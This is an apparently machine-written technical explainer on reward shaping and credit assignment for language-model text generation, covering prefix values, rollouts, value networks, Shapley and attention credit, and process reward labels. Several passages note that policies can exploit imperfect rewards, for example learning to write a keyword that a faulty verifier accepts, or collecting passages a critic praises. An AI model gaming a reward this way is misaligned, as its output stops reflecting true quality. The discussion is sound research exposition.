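# Learned reward shaping in text generation when the sequence-level score is sparse, noisy or an imperfect proxy

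## Generating text when only the finished text is scored

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions and learns from numerical rewards. Reward shaping adds intermediate rewards to a task whose own reward comes only at the end. In text generation, that final reward is a score for the whole summary, translation or solution, given after the last word. Learned reward shaping uses data to estimate what an unfinished text is worth under that score, so that it can reward individual words or sentences.

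Language models can learn to write without a score. Ordinary training uses human-written examples and raises the probability the model gives to each next token (a word or a piece of one). This has two known weaknesses. The model learns to continue text that people wrote, but when generating it must continue its own text, including any mistakes. Training also maximizes the likelihood of the examples, which may not match the quality of the output. Lee, Lee and Hwang (2023), in *Learning to Rank Generation with Pairwise Partial Rewards*, trained a model this way on pairs of paraphrased questions, and it copied the source question word for word in 38.56% of its outputs. A score that penalizes copying could correct this habit. Reinforcement learning can train on such a score, even one that only counts matching words and so provides no gradient. Zhang (2025), in *Towards better dense rewards in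 Reinforcement Learning Applications*, gives word-overlap scores for summaries and human preferences in dialogue as typical targets.

A finished text's utility is the score it receives. The most common utility for summaries is ROUGE, which Lin introduced in *ROUGE* (2004). It measures how many words and word sequences a summary shares with a human-written reference summary, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the reference reads "the council approved the budget" and the summary reads "the council passed the budget", four of the five words match and the single-word version of ROUGE is 0.8. Learned quality models are neural networks trained to predict a score from human ratings or from human choices between two texts. Those trained on choices are usually called reward models. A language-model judge is a general-purpose model that grades the text according to given instructions. People can also rate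 the text themselves. For the SummEval dataset, experts graded news summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Where a task has a right answer, the utility often comes from a verifier, a program or model that marks a finished answer as right or wrong, for example by comparing it with an answer key. Despite the newer options, *References Matter* (2025) found ROUGE in 79% of recent papers on summarisation.

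### A decision at every token

Reinforcement learning needs a description of the task in terms of states, actions and rewards, and text generation fits one easily. Lee and colleagues set it out as follows. The state is the prefix: the prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far, $y_{\le t}$. The action is the choice of the next token, $y_{t+1}$. The new state is the old prefix with that token on the end, so no chance enters between the action and its immediate result. The policy, the rule for choosing actions, is the language model itself, which gives every possible next token a probability $\pi(y_{t+1} \mid x, y_{\le t})$. The reward at step $t$ is

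$$R_t = \begin{cases} u(y;x) & \text{if } t = |y| \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $u(y;x)$ is the utility of the finished text $y$ for the prompt $x$, and $|y|$ is its length. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected utility, $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[u(y;x)]$.

Nobody can compute that expectation exactly, because there are too many possible texts to score. *Sequence Prediction with Unlabeled Data by Reward Function Learning* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues) reports translation experiments with an English vocabulary of 22,822 words and sentences of up to 50 words, which allows about $10^{218}$ sequences of full length. Training therefore samples a few texts from the policy, scores them, and makes the higher-scoring ones more probable.

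A single score for a whole text does not show which parts raised or lowered it. Suppose a summary of a news article reads, "The city council passed its budget on Tuesday. The vote was unanimous. Bus fares will rise in June." The article reports a vote of five to four, but the rest of the summary is correct. The summary gets a utility of 0.4, which does not show that the second sentence is wrong. Working out which choices earned or lost a reward is the credit assignment problem.

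REINFORCE, the simplest training method of this family, subtracts a baseline from the utility and applies the result to every token alike, without trying to separate good tokens from bad ones within a single text. If the baseline is 0.5, the utility of an average summary of this article, every token here gets −0.1, and the policy becomes a little less likely to write the two true sentences as well as the false one. Correcting this takes many samples, in which other summaries combine the same true sentences with a correct account of the vote and score higher. Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues (2016), in *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction*, point out that such one-sample estimates have very high variance, which grows quickly with the number of steps.

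The number of steps has grown greatly since then. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, Zhang (2026) gives typical lengths of about 500 tokens for a school-level mathematics problem and 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition problems. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a popular method that compares several texts sampled for the same prompt, still gives every token of a text the same credit. Zhang considers this crude but workable for shorter texts.

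### What an unfinished text is worth

A way out is to ask, at each point in the text, how good the finished text is likely to be. The answer is the prefix value. Its usual definition is an average over the ways in which the text might continue:

$$V^{\pi}(x, y_{\le t}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x,\, y_{\le t})}\big[u(y;x)\big].$$

The value of a prefix is the mean utility of the texts that the policy $\pi$ produces when it completes the prefix many times. The value of a finished text is its utility. Lee and colleagues instead use the highest utility among the sampled texts that begin with the prefix, and the two definitions can give different results.

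The superscript $\pi$ matters because the value of a prefix depends on the policy that will complete it. A promising but difficult opening may have a high value under a strong model and a low value under a weak one. Bahdanau and colleagues compute the value under the policy being trained, which changes during training. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, compute it under a fixed base model.

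A rollout is one such completion, sampled from a policy in order to score it. With $K$ rollouts $y^{(1)}, \dots, y^{(K)}$ from the same prefix, the estimate of the value is their mean utility:

$$\hat{V}(x, y_{\le t}) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} u\big(y^{(k)};x\big).$$

Suppose four rollouts from the first sentence of the council summary score 0.9, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.5, giving an average of 0.7 as the value estimate. Four more, from the first two sentences, score 0.4, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, so the estimate falls to 0.4, and the fall coincides with the false claim about the vote. These two estimates require writing and scoring eight extra texts. A learned value model avoids most of that work at generation time by predicting the value directly from the prefix, although *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) keeps rollouts for cases where the learned predictions are unreliable.

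Reward shaping turns these values into rewards. It needs a potential, a function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to every prefix, and it pays the change in potential at each step on top of the task's own reward:

$$R'_t = R_t + \Phi(x, y_{\le t}) - \Phi(x, y_{\le t-1}),$$

with $\Phi$ set to zero for finished texts. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that extra rewards of this form leave the best policy unchanged. The prefix value is a natural potential. Treat each sentence of the council summary as one step, and let the value be 0.5 before the first word, 0.7 after the first sentence and 0.4 after the second. The first sentence then earns $0.7 - 0.5 = 0.2$. The second earns $0.4 - 0.7 = -0.3$. The third brings in the utility of 0.4 and gives up the potential of 0.4, which makes zero. The three rewards add up to −0.1, the same figure that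 REINFORCE gave to every token, but now the false sentence carries the loss.

Another possible potential is the score of the unfinished text. Bahdanau and colleagues scored each partial translation and used the change from one score to the next as the reward, because a single score at the end gave their value model very little to learn from. Wu and colleagues did the same. This takes little computation when the utility is a word count, but it measures how much of the reference the text has covered so far, not how good the finished text is likely to be. A good opening sentence covers little of a three-sentence reference, however well the rest turns out.

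Prefix values can be used to train a policy or to guide a fixed one. Bahdanau and colleagues use them for training. A second network, the critic, predicts the value of each possible next token, and training shifts the language model's probabilities towards tokens with high predicted values. Mudgal and colleagues leave the language model unchanged and run a separate prefix scorer beside it, which raises the probability of high-value continuations during generation. Guidance makes it easy to swap one utility for another but requires extra computation for every text. A trained policy doesn't need this extra computation, but its weights already reflect whatever the utility rewarded.

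### Sparse scores, random errors and systematic errors

Everything so far took the utility at its word. In practice the designer cares about the true quality of the text, and the utility is a stand-in. It helps to write the difference out:

$$u(y;x) = q(y;x) + b(y;x) + \varepsilon.$$

Here $q$ is the true quality, $b$ is the systematic error and $\varepsilon$ is the random error.

Someone has to decide what counts as true quality. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (Wei and Jia, 2021) defines the quality of a text generator as the average over infinitely many human judgements of its output. Under that definition, human ratings are noisy but unbiased. Automatic metrics are less noisy but biased, and in the paper's summarisation data, bias made up nearly all of ROUGE's error in ranking systems. If true quality instead means careful human judgement, hurried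 raters can be biased too. A similar decision is needed for verifiers, because, as *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) observes, accepting a correct answer that rests on flawed reasoning is a verifier error only if the designer wanted to reward the reasoning.

The distinction between random and systematic error comes from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026), which applies it to verifiers. An error is random if, given the true reward, it does not depend on the prompt or the text. For example, a verifier might flip one mark in five by chance. These flips can only lower the scores of right answers and raise those of wrong ones, so $\varepsilon$ need not average to zero. The error is still random because two texts of equal quality are equally likely to be misjudged. The policy cannot change that likelihood, and the error rates for right and wrong answers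 stay constant throughout training.

A systematic error depends on some feature of the text. One verifier that Egashira and colleagues built accepts any answer that contains a chosen keyword, right or wrong. Its error rate can start near zero and climb, because the policy can learn to write the keyword. Systematic errors can also lower the scores of good texts. Gupta and Joshi note that a checker that compares strings may reject "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2". *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) notes that ROUGE gives a factually correct summary a lower score for using synonyms. Averaging over more rollouts reduces the scatter that random errors cause but does not reduce a systematic error.

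The equation has no term for sparsity. A utility is sparse when it arrives once per text and often does not distinguish the texts that the policy samples, which can happen even when $b$ and $\varepsilon$ are both zero. Suppose GRPO samples eight answers to a hard problem and a flawless verifier marks all eight wrong. GRPO credits each answer with its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation plus a small constant. Every reward is 0, so every credit is 0 and the policy learns nothing from the group, even though the verifier made no mistake. Gupta and Joshi describe such groups as common even with a correct verifier. Wu and colleagues met the same problem in translation and summarisation, where the reward is zero for most of the sequences that a model could write. Sparsity is a shortage of information, and a more accurate utility does not necessarily relieve it.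 A coarse pass-or-fail judge can have all three defects at once.

### A summary with two continuations

One small example will serve for all of this. A policy is summarising a news report about a court ruling and has written its opening sentence. It can go on in either of two ways. Continuation A restates the terms of the ruling, which is safe and a little dull. Continuation B sets out to explain why the judges disagreed, and the policy sometimes manages this and more often garbles it. The finished summaries have these utilities:

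| Continuation | Utility of the finished summary | Probability, given the continuation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The probabilities are specific to this policy, and a better one would garble B less often. The middle column lists utilities, which don't measure how a careful reader would judge the same summaries.

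## Computing the value of an unfinished text

While the policy is writing the court summary, the training program has no table of possible endings. It must estimate the prefix's value, or at least assign a reward to the latest part, using only the prefix, a utility meant for finished texts and limited computation. The methods for doing this need different amounts of computation, and several produce rewards without estimating the prefix's value at all.

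### Scoring the prefix as it stands

The cheapest method uses the score of the unfinished text as the potential, so each step earns the change in that score:

$$r_t = u(y_{\le t};x) - u(y_{\le t-1};x).$$

These rewards add up to the final score over a whole text. Bahdanau and colleagues used the method for German-to-English translation, with BLEU as the utility. BLEU measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference. The intermediate rewards raised their system's validation score slightly, from 22.61 to 23.16 out of 100.

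*Summary Level Training of Sentence Rewriting for Abstractive Summarization* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2019) applies the method to news. One network picks sentences from the article and another rewrites each of them more briefly. After every pick, the program computes ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that the summary so far and the reference share in the same order, with gaps allowed. The picking network's reward is the change in this score. A sentence that repeats what the summary already covers therefore earns little reward, even if it would match the reference well on its own.

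The score of a partial summary is a good guide for choosing whole sentences. Bae and colleagues rewrote every sentence of each article and searched for the set of rewritten sentences closest to the reference summary. Adding whichever sentence raised the score most at each step gave a single-word ROUGE of 55.27 out of 100. Trying all combinations of up to five sentences scored only slightly higher, at 55.51, and matching each reference sentence separately scored 52.09.

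The gains in training were smaller. On the CNN/Daily Mail news dataset, reinforcement learning raised ROUGE-L from 37.83 to 38.51. A run that scored each sentence on its own reached 38.41, while one that used the change in the summary's score reached 38.44. The gap grew to 0.33 when a further step reduced repetition. Both runs gave a reward for every sentence, so the comparison doesn't show what intermediate rewards add to a final score.

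Scoring prefixes works less well when the steps are words or clauses and the writer may use its own words. Take a 20-word reference and the single-word version of ROUGE, computed as F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the summary's words that match) and recall (the share of the reference's words that the summary covers). A five-word prefix in which every word matches has a precision of 1 and a recall of 5/20:

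$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} = 0.40.$$

The policy now adds a correct five-word clause that shares no words with the reference. Recall stays at 0.25, precision drops to 0.5 and F1 falls to 0.33, so the reward for this correct clause is −0.07. If the clause had instead made a false claim using five more of the reference's words, F1 would have risen to 0.67 and the reward would have been +0.27. Using only ROUGE recall would remove the penalty for the correct clause, but its reward would still be zero.

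A learned reward model does not need matching words, but it is trained on finished texts. Zhang's 2025 proposal on dense rewards notes that unfinished texts fall outside this training data and that their rewards are often inaccurate. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, provide evidence from a general-purpose assistant. They trained one policy on the changes in a whole-response model's score from sentence to sentence, and another with a reward model built for sentences. A judge model compared their answers to 805 prompts and preferred the second policy's in 76.5% of cases. The second policy's win rate against the model before reinforcement learning was similar, at 79.1%, so rewarding changes in the whole-response score seems to have achieved very little. Training with the same whole-response model worked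 much better when it scored only finished answers; the second policy's win rate against the resulting policy was 58.5%. Correcting for answer length narrows these gaps but keeps their order.

### Finishing the text several times

Rollouts avoid the problem of scoring unfinished texts because the utility is applied only to finished ones. The mean score of the completions is an unbiased estimate of the prefix value if they are sampled from the policy being evaluated.

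*Paraphrase Generation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2017) used this method to train a network that rewrites questions. A second network, the evaluator, scored how well the finished paraphrase preserved the meaning. To value each position in a sentence, the program completed the sentence from that point four times and averaged the evaluator's scores. Sentences had at most 20 words, so one paraphrase required up to 76 extra completions. The number of generated tokens grows with the square of the length. Four rollouts from every position of a 500-token solution would generate about half a million tokens, a thousand times the length of the solution. Valuing only the ends of sentences requires far fewer tokens.

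Li and colleagues rewarded each word with the value of the prefix it completes, not the change in value. On average both choices push the policy in the same direction, because the value before a word does not depend on which word the policy then picks, but they differ in noise. In the council summary, the false sentence gets −0.3 if the reward is the change in value and +0.4 if it is the value alone. With the value alone, the policy learns that the sentence was bad only by comparison with other samples that earned more. To address this, Li and colleagues based each word's reward partly on how its value ranked among the positions in the same sentence and partly on how the whole sentence ranked in its batch. They found that this rescaling helped substantially with their learned evaluators but not with ROUGE.

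Human assessors rated 300 of the paraphrased questions for closeness in meaning, from 1 to 5. The policy trained with the evaluator averaged 4.08, compared with 3.56 for a policy trained with ROUGE and 3.23 for a policy without reinforcement learning. Both policies trained with reinforcement learning used rollouts, so the gap of 0.52 between them reflects the better utility and does not measure the effect of rollouts.

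Any fault in the utility also affects the values estimated from rollouts. Li and colleagues give the example of paraphrasing "how far is Earth from Sun" when the reference is "how many miles is it from Earth to Sun". The correct paraphrase "what is the distance between Sun and Earth" shares three words with the reference and has a single-word F1 of 0.35, while copying the original question unchanged would score 0.67. If ROUGE is the utility, rollouts that end in the good paraphrase lower the estimated value of the prefix "what is the distance".

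The value of a prefix depends on the policy, so estimates of it go out of date as the policy improves. Four rollouts give only a rough mean, and the number a task needs depends on how often the rollouts' scores differ.

### Training a network to predict the value

The simplest way to train a value network is regression. The policy writes a text, the utility scores it, and every prefix of the text becomes a training example with that score as its label. Training minimises the squared error

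$$\mathbb{E}\big[(V_\theta(x, y_{\le t}) - u(y;x))^2\big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights of the network. The prediction with the smallest squared error is the mean of the labels, which is why this procedure estimates the prefix value. In the court summary, a prefix that has taken continuation B arrives with the label 0.9 three times in ten and 0.3 seven times in ten. The network should settle on 0.48, although no finished summary has that score. Mudgal and colleagues train their prefix scorer in this way for controlled decoding, and also by the alternative, temporal-difference learning.

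Temporal-difference learning fits each value to the values one step later. The target for a prefix is the average of the network's own predictions for the prefixes that could follow it, weighted by the policy's probabilities:

$$V(x, y_{\le t}) \leftarrow \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid x, y_{\le t})\, V(x, y_{\le t}a),$$

where $y_{\le t}a$ is the prefix with the token $a$ added. Only the last step uses the utility itself. Suppose the policy chooses continuations A and B equally often. The target for the opening sentence is then $0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.48 = 0.54$. Regression would reach the same figure eventually, but from single labels of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.3. The price of the steadier target is that it depends on predictions that may be wrong. If the network currently values B at 0.9, the target for the opening becomes 0.75, and the error moves back to every earlier prefix.

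Bahdanau and colleagues trained their critic by temporal-difference learning, which mattered much more than the intermediate rewards. Without it, validation BLEU fell from 23.16 to 16.36.

The method needed several safeguards. A slowly changing copy of the critic computed the targets, and a slowly changing copy of the policy wrote the sample translations, because two networks that learn from each other's output can reinforce each other's mistakes. Without the copy of the critic, the critic's squared error fell, but its values became very unreliable for training the policy. A low error on targets that the network itself produces is therefore weak evidence that the values are right. The critic could also value rare words far too highly, because the policy almost never tries most of the words that the critic has to value. A penalty that pulled all predictions towards their mean kept training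 from diverging.

Two features of this critic limit its use elsewhere. It reads the reference translation, which helps it predict a score that depends on that reference but prevents its use in generating new text. It also learns from the intermediate rewards, so it predicts how much BLEU the rest of the translation will add, and the score of the prefix must be added to get the expected final score.

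Value networks have since become a routine part of training. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a common method that limits how far each update can move the policy, trains one alongside the policy. Without discounting of later rewards, it credits token $t$ with

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{k=t}^{|y|} \lambda^{k-t}\big(R_k + V(x, y_{\le k}) - V(x, y_{\le k-1})\big),$$

where the value of the finished text is set to zero in the last term. Each bracket is the shaped reward $R'_k$ with the prefix value as the potential. With $\lambda = 0$ a token is credited only with its own change in value, and with $\lambda = 1$ it is credited with the final utility minus the value before the token. Later papers often compare a new method with PPO on a "sparse" reward. That baseline already includes a learned prefix value, so the comparison measures what the new rewards add to one.

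### Dividing up the final score

Redistribution divides a finished text's single score among its tokens so that the shares add up to the score. Attention-Based Credit (ABC), which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2024, bases the shares on the reward model's attention weights, which determine how much each token contributes when the model computes its output. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes ABC as dividing the score in proportion to the attention weights in the model's last layer. This takes almost no extra computation, because the reward model computes the weights anyway.

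The resulting rewards do not estimate the prefix value, or even quality. If the council summary scores 0.4 and its three sentences receive 20%, 30% and 50% of the attention, their rewards are 0.08, 0.12 and 0.20, so the false sentence gets a larger reward than the true one before it. Attention weights are never negative, so ABC cannot give a harmful phrase a negative reward when the text has a positive score. Cao and colleagues also criticise ABC for ignoring the earlier layers, where the reward model does much of its processing. In their example from a film review, most of the credit goes to tokens near the end, including the full stop.

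Their own method, SCAR, replaces attention with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The players are the parts of the text, such as tokens, phrases or sentences. A part's share is the amount by which adding it raises the score, averaged over every order in which the parts could be added. For a text with $N$ parts, the share of part $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

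where $S$ runs over the sets of parts that leave out $i$, and $v(S)$ is the reward model's score for a text with only the parts in $S$ present and blanks in place of the others. Shares can be negative, and they add up to the final score.

Text is written in only one order, but averaging over all orders also scores sentences without the ones that precede them. Suppose a summary begins "The city council passed its budget on Tuesday", which scores 0.2 by itself, and the policy must choose the next sentence. "Bus fares will rise in June" makes sense alone, but "It did so by five votes to four" needs the first sentence to make sense.

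| Second sentence | Score alone | Score of both sentences | Share of the first | Share of the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus fares will rise in June. | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| It did so by five votes to four. | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

The summary with the vote is better, but its second sentence gets less credit than the one about bus fares, because half of the benefit goes to the first sentence, which the policy has already written. Policy-gradient training usually credits a token only with rewards from that point on, so in this example it would favour the bus fares. The change in the prefix score would rank the two second sentences correctly, giving 0.5 to the vote and 0.4 to the bus fares.

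Cao and colleagues state a theorem that their rewards leave the best policy unchanged. The total for each finished text does stay the same, but the result of Ng and colleagues requires a potential that depends only on the prefix, and a Shapley share also depends on what comes later. SCAR can instead give part of the score at the end of the text, which weakens the effect. In this example, giving more than 60% of the score at the end restores the right order.

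Computing the shares exactly for a text of $N$ parts takes $2^N$ scores. A text of ten sentences needs 1,024, all but one of them for versions with sentences missing. Cao and colleagues reduce the number of scores by treating phrases or sentences as single parts and by adding related parts in blocks, so that the number grows with the square of $N$. They list among SCAR's limitations the assumption that a reward model can score partial texts meaningfully, so Zhang's proposal seems too generous in presenting SCAR as a solution to the problem of scoring them.

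The method nevertheless did well in practice. Cao and colleagues used PPO to train a one-billion-parameter policy to summarise posts from the TL;DR dataset, which pairs Reddit posts with summaries written by the posters. Averaged over five runs, the mean reward on test posts was 1.60 with the score paid at the end, 1.68 with the score spread evenly over the tokens, and 4.35 with SCAR. Spreading the score evenly made almost no difference, so SCAR's gain came from how it divided the score, not from giving more rewards. These figures come from the reward model used to train the policies, but a separate judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also favoured SCAR. In a comparison of 1,000 summaries, it preferred SCAR's to those of ordinary PPO in 61.2% of cases and to ABC's in 60.3%. In a comparison at equal computing time, with only one run per method, SCAR reached higher rewards than the other methods when the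 parts were phrases but fell behind ABC when they were single tokens.

According to Cao and colleagues, a related 2025 method by Koo and colleagues estimates each token's credit with interpretability tools, then searches for the best way to combine the estimates into a reward. That search requires an extra loop around training, which SCAR avoids.

### Asking a second model about each part

A language model can also read the text and point out what is good or bad in it. *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (Cao, Shu and colleagues, 2024) calls this model a critic, though it doesn't predict a future score as Bahdanau and colleagues' critic does. Its prompt contains a task description, three worked examples, the policy's text and, optionally, the final reward. In the paper's sentiment task, the critic marks positive and negative passages, and each token in them gets +1 or −1 accordingly. The program multiplies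 these values by a small weight and adds them to the final reward.

For summarisation, Cao and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the critic and the much smaller GPT-2 Large as the policy, again on TL;DR. They compared the same policy before reinforcement learning, after ordinary PPO and after PPO with the critic:

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Preference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written examples only | 34.78 | 26.97 | 2.34 |
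| PPO | 30.81 | 22.11 | 3.25 |
| PPO with the critic's rewards | 29.32 | 20.17 | 3.88 |

A rise in the preference score is expected because the score comes from the reward model used in training, while overlap with the reference fell. Human ratings help decide between these two measures. Five raters assessed 200 summaries and rated those from the policy trained with the critic highest on coverage, coherence and factual accuracy, with the clearest advantage in accuracy. The gain may have causes other than the critic's greater ability, because Llama 2 also improved over PPO when it served as both policy and critic.

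Cao and colleagues ran a control experiment on reducing toxic language to test whether the position of the rewards mattered. They rewarded the same proportion of tokens but chose them at random, and the benefit disappeared. This agrees with the SCAR experiment, where spreading the score evenly worked poorly.

The critic scores the quality of a passage rather than the likely quality of the finished text, so a dull but necessary opening may earn no reward. Its rewards are also added to the final reward and never subtracted later, so they can change which text earns the most. In the sentiment task, each token the critic rated as good added 0.2. A text with a final reward of −2 and ten such tokens has a total of zero, and adding more raises it further. The critic stays fixed during training, and Cao and colleagues expect scoring to become harder as the policy improves.

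Qiu and colleagues instead build sentence rewards into the reward model. The reward for sentence $c_i$ is the change in a learned score:

$$\hat{r}(c_i) = r(x, c_1, \dots, c_i) - r(x, c_1, \dots, c_{i-1}).$$

The score of the whole response is a weighted sum, $\sum_i w_i \hat{r}(c_i)$, and training adjusts the model until preferred responses score higher than rejected ones, without needing labels for individual sentences. If the weights are all equal, the intermediate values cancel, leaving only those at the beginning and the end, and training again teaches the model only to score whole responses. Qiu and colleagues therefore let the model learn the weights by comparing each prefix with the complete response.

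Their experiments support this reasoning. A policy trained on sentence rewards from the version with averaging won only 24.8% of comparisons with the full method, close to the 23.5% won by the policy trained on the changes in an ordinary whole-response model's score.

In its most direct test of intermediate rewards, the same paper trained two policies with the same fixed reward model. One received a weighted reward after each sentence, and the other received the sum of those rewards at the end. The policy with sentence rewards won 55.8% of comparisons, or 53.4% after the length correction. This advantage is modest, and the test used assistant responses, not summaries. The result also depends on dividing the text correctly, since the win rate against the standard version fell to 39% with a smaller, less accurate sentence splitter.

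Of all these methods, only rollouts, regression and temporal-difference learning aim at the prefix value as defined earlier:

| Estimator | Quantity estimated | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the prefix | Quality of the prefix as if it were finished | Penalises correct wording that differs from the reference; reward models misjudge unfinished texts |
| Mean of several rollouts | Mean utility of the policy's completions | High cost for long texts; noisy with few rollouts |
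| Regression on final scores | The same mean, predicted by a network | Noisy labels; values go out of date as the policy changes |
| Temporal-difference learning | The same mean, learned from predictions one step later | Errors spread to earlier prefixes; rare tokens get inflated values |
| Attention redistribution | Each token's share of the reward model's attention | Rewards harmful passages in texts with positive scores |
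| Shapley redistribution | Average effect of adding a part, over all orders | Undervalues sentences that depend on earlier ones |
| A critic model's marks | Quality of a passage in the critic's judgement | Policy can gain by collecting praised passages |
| Sentence-level reward model | Weighted change in a learned score | Depends on the sentence splitter and the learned weights |

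## Valuing a prefix by its average or its best completion

A prefix can also reasonably be valued by the utility of its best completion instead of the average over its completions. The two methods can rank prefixes in opposite orders even when the utility is perfect and every estimate is exact. If the utilities in the court summary example equal true quality, continuation A ranks higher by average, because it always leads to 0.6 while continuation B averages 0.48. B ranks higher by best completion, because the best summary that begins with B scores 0.9.

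The right ranking depends on what happens after the choice. If the policy completes the summary as it does now and the reader gets the first result, A is better by 0.12 on average. If the program can write several endings and keep the highest-scoring one, extra endings raise the expected utility of B but not of A. The chance that $n$ endings for B are all garbled is $0.7^n$, so the expected utility of the best is $0.9 - 0.6 \times 0.7^n$. Two endings give 0.61, slightly more than A, and four give 0.76.

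Improving the policy can also make B the better choice. If the policy finishes B well with probability $p$, the average value of B is $0.3 + 0.6p$, which passes 0.6 once $p$ exceeds one half. Because $p$ is currently 0.3, training on the average makes B less likely, even though every B summary the policy samples also helps it learn the good ending. Valuing B by its best completion assumes that the policy will learn that ending.

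The choice of definition also changes which steps earn a shaping reward. Suppose the policy picks A and B equally often, so that the opening sentence has an average value of 0.54 and a best completion of 0.9. The changes in potential are then:

| Step | Potential: average | Potential: best completion |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing A | +0.06 | −0.30 |
| Choosing B | −0.06 | 0 |
| Finishing B well | +0.42 | 0 |
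| Garbling B | −0.18 | −0.60 |

If a prefix's potential is the score of its best completion, no step can earn a positive reward, because adding words can only rule out completions. The policy receives a penalty when it rules out the best one and zero otherwise. The totals of the two columns over a whole summary differ by 0.36 whichever summary the policy writes, and the theorem of Ng and colleagues applies to both.

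### Right and wrong answers

The average and the best completion disagree less when the verifier gives only 0 or 1. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes two common ways to label a step in a mathematical solution from $K$ rollouts. Soft estimation uses the average score, which is the share of rollouts that reach the right answer, and hard estimation uses the best score, which is 1 if at least one rollout does. The two methods cannot rank two prefixes in opposite orders, but hard estimation creates many ties, since a step with one success in eight gets the same label as a step with eight in eight.

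The hard label also depends on the number of rollouts, because the "best completion" is in practice the best of those sampled. A prefix from which the policy succeeds 10% of the time has a 0.10 probability of being labeled 1 with one rollout and a 0.57 probability with eight.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares hard and soft labels on 3 million training examples, with eight completions per step. Models trained on the two kinds of label performed about equally well at first, but hard labels were substantially better after the data was filtered. The paper explains that many correct steps have success rates below 1, so soft labels blur the boundary between correct and incorrect steps. This is a reason to prefer hard labels for judging whether a step is correct, which is different from estimating the chance of success from that step, since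 a correct step can leave most of a hard problem unsolved.

Hard labels can also mark wrong steps as correct. *GenPRM* (2025) reports that many steps with at least one successful completion were wrong. It instead divides the success rate after a step by the rate before it. If a step cuts the successes from six in eight to one in eight, its hard label is still 1, but the ratio is 0.17. Averages can mislead a search. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) warns that value estimates from rollouts can be too pessimistic, so the search drops paths that might have led to the right answer.

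### Pairwise Partial Rewards

Lee and colleagues use the best completion to train a policy on graded utilities. Their method, Pairwise Partial Rewards (PPR), works as follows:

1. For each source text, the policy produces a set of candidates by beam search. This procedure extends several prefixes in parallel and keeps only the most probable ones at each step. The number it keeps is the beam size, which was 32 in PPR's training.
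2. The program merges the candidates into a prefix tree. Texts with the same opening share a path up to the first token on which they differ.
3. Each node of the tree gets the highest utility among the finished texts below it. With $Y$ as the set of candidates,

$$V_T(y_{\le t}) = \max_{y' \in Y:\; y'_{\le t} = y_{\le t}} u(y';x).$$

4. Wherever the tree branches, the program pairs the next token that has the highest value with each of its rivals. It compares nothing else.
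5. For a prefix $v$ with a better token $w_i$ and a worse token $w_j$, training minimises the margin loss

$$\max\big(0,\; \pi(w_j \mid x, v) - \pi(w_i \mid x, v) + \lambda\big), \qquad \lambda = 0.5.$$

The loss is zero only when the better token's probability exceeds the worse one's by at least 0.5. It doesn't depend on how much their utilities differ, so utilities of 0.90 and 0.89 have the same effect as 0.9 and 0.3. The policy also trains on the human-written reference and on its own best candidate, which serves as a second reference.

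Suppose beam search returns three court summaries, one with A, one with a good B and one with a garbled B. The tree branches after the opening sentence, where B's best completion scores 0.9 and A's scores 0.6, so training makes B more likely. The tree branches again inside B, where training favours the good ending. If each branch is a choice between two tokens, both losses reach zero when the preferred token has a probability of 0.75. Training on the best completion therefore raises B's average to $0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.75 = 0.75$, which is also higher than A's 0.6.

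This works only if the policy can learn the second choice. If a good explanation of the judges' disagreement needs facts missing from the article, the policy may learn to start with B on every new article and still garble most of the explanations. Noisy utilities add another risk, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high.

Lee and colleagues rank pairs of prefixes because they consider it too ambitious to estimate accurate values for arbitrary prefixes. Such values would have to put all prefixes in a single order, including prefixes from unrelated parts of the tree, which a policy that writes one token at a time never has to choose between. The two prefixes in a PPR pair differ only in their last token, so the policy has to learn the effect of a single step. Both tokens also survived the beam search, so they are already likely under the policy, and it could easily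 pick the wrong one.

### Two tests with beam search

If a policy's probabilities reflect how good the finished text will be, a larger beam should help, or at least do no harm, because it keeps prefixes that a smaller beam would have dropped too early. Lee and colleagues call this property beam monotonicity. Their second test, beam resilience, requires that the score not fall much when the beam shrinks. With a beam of 1, the policy takes the most probable token at each step, so a good prefix survives only if each of its tokens is ranked first.

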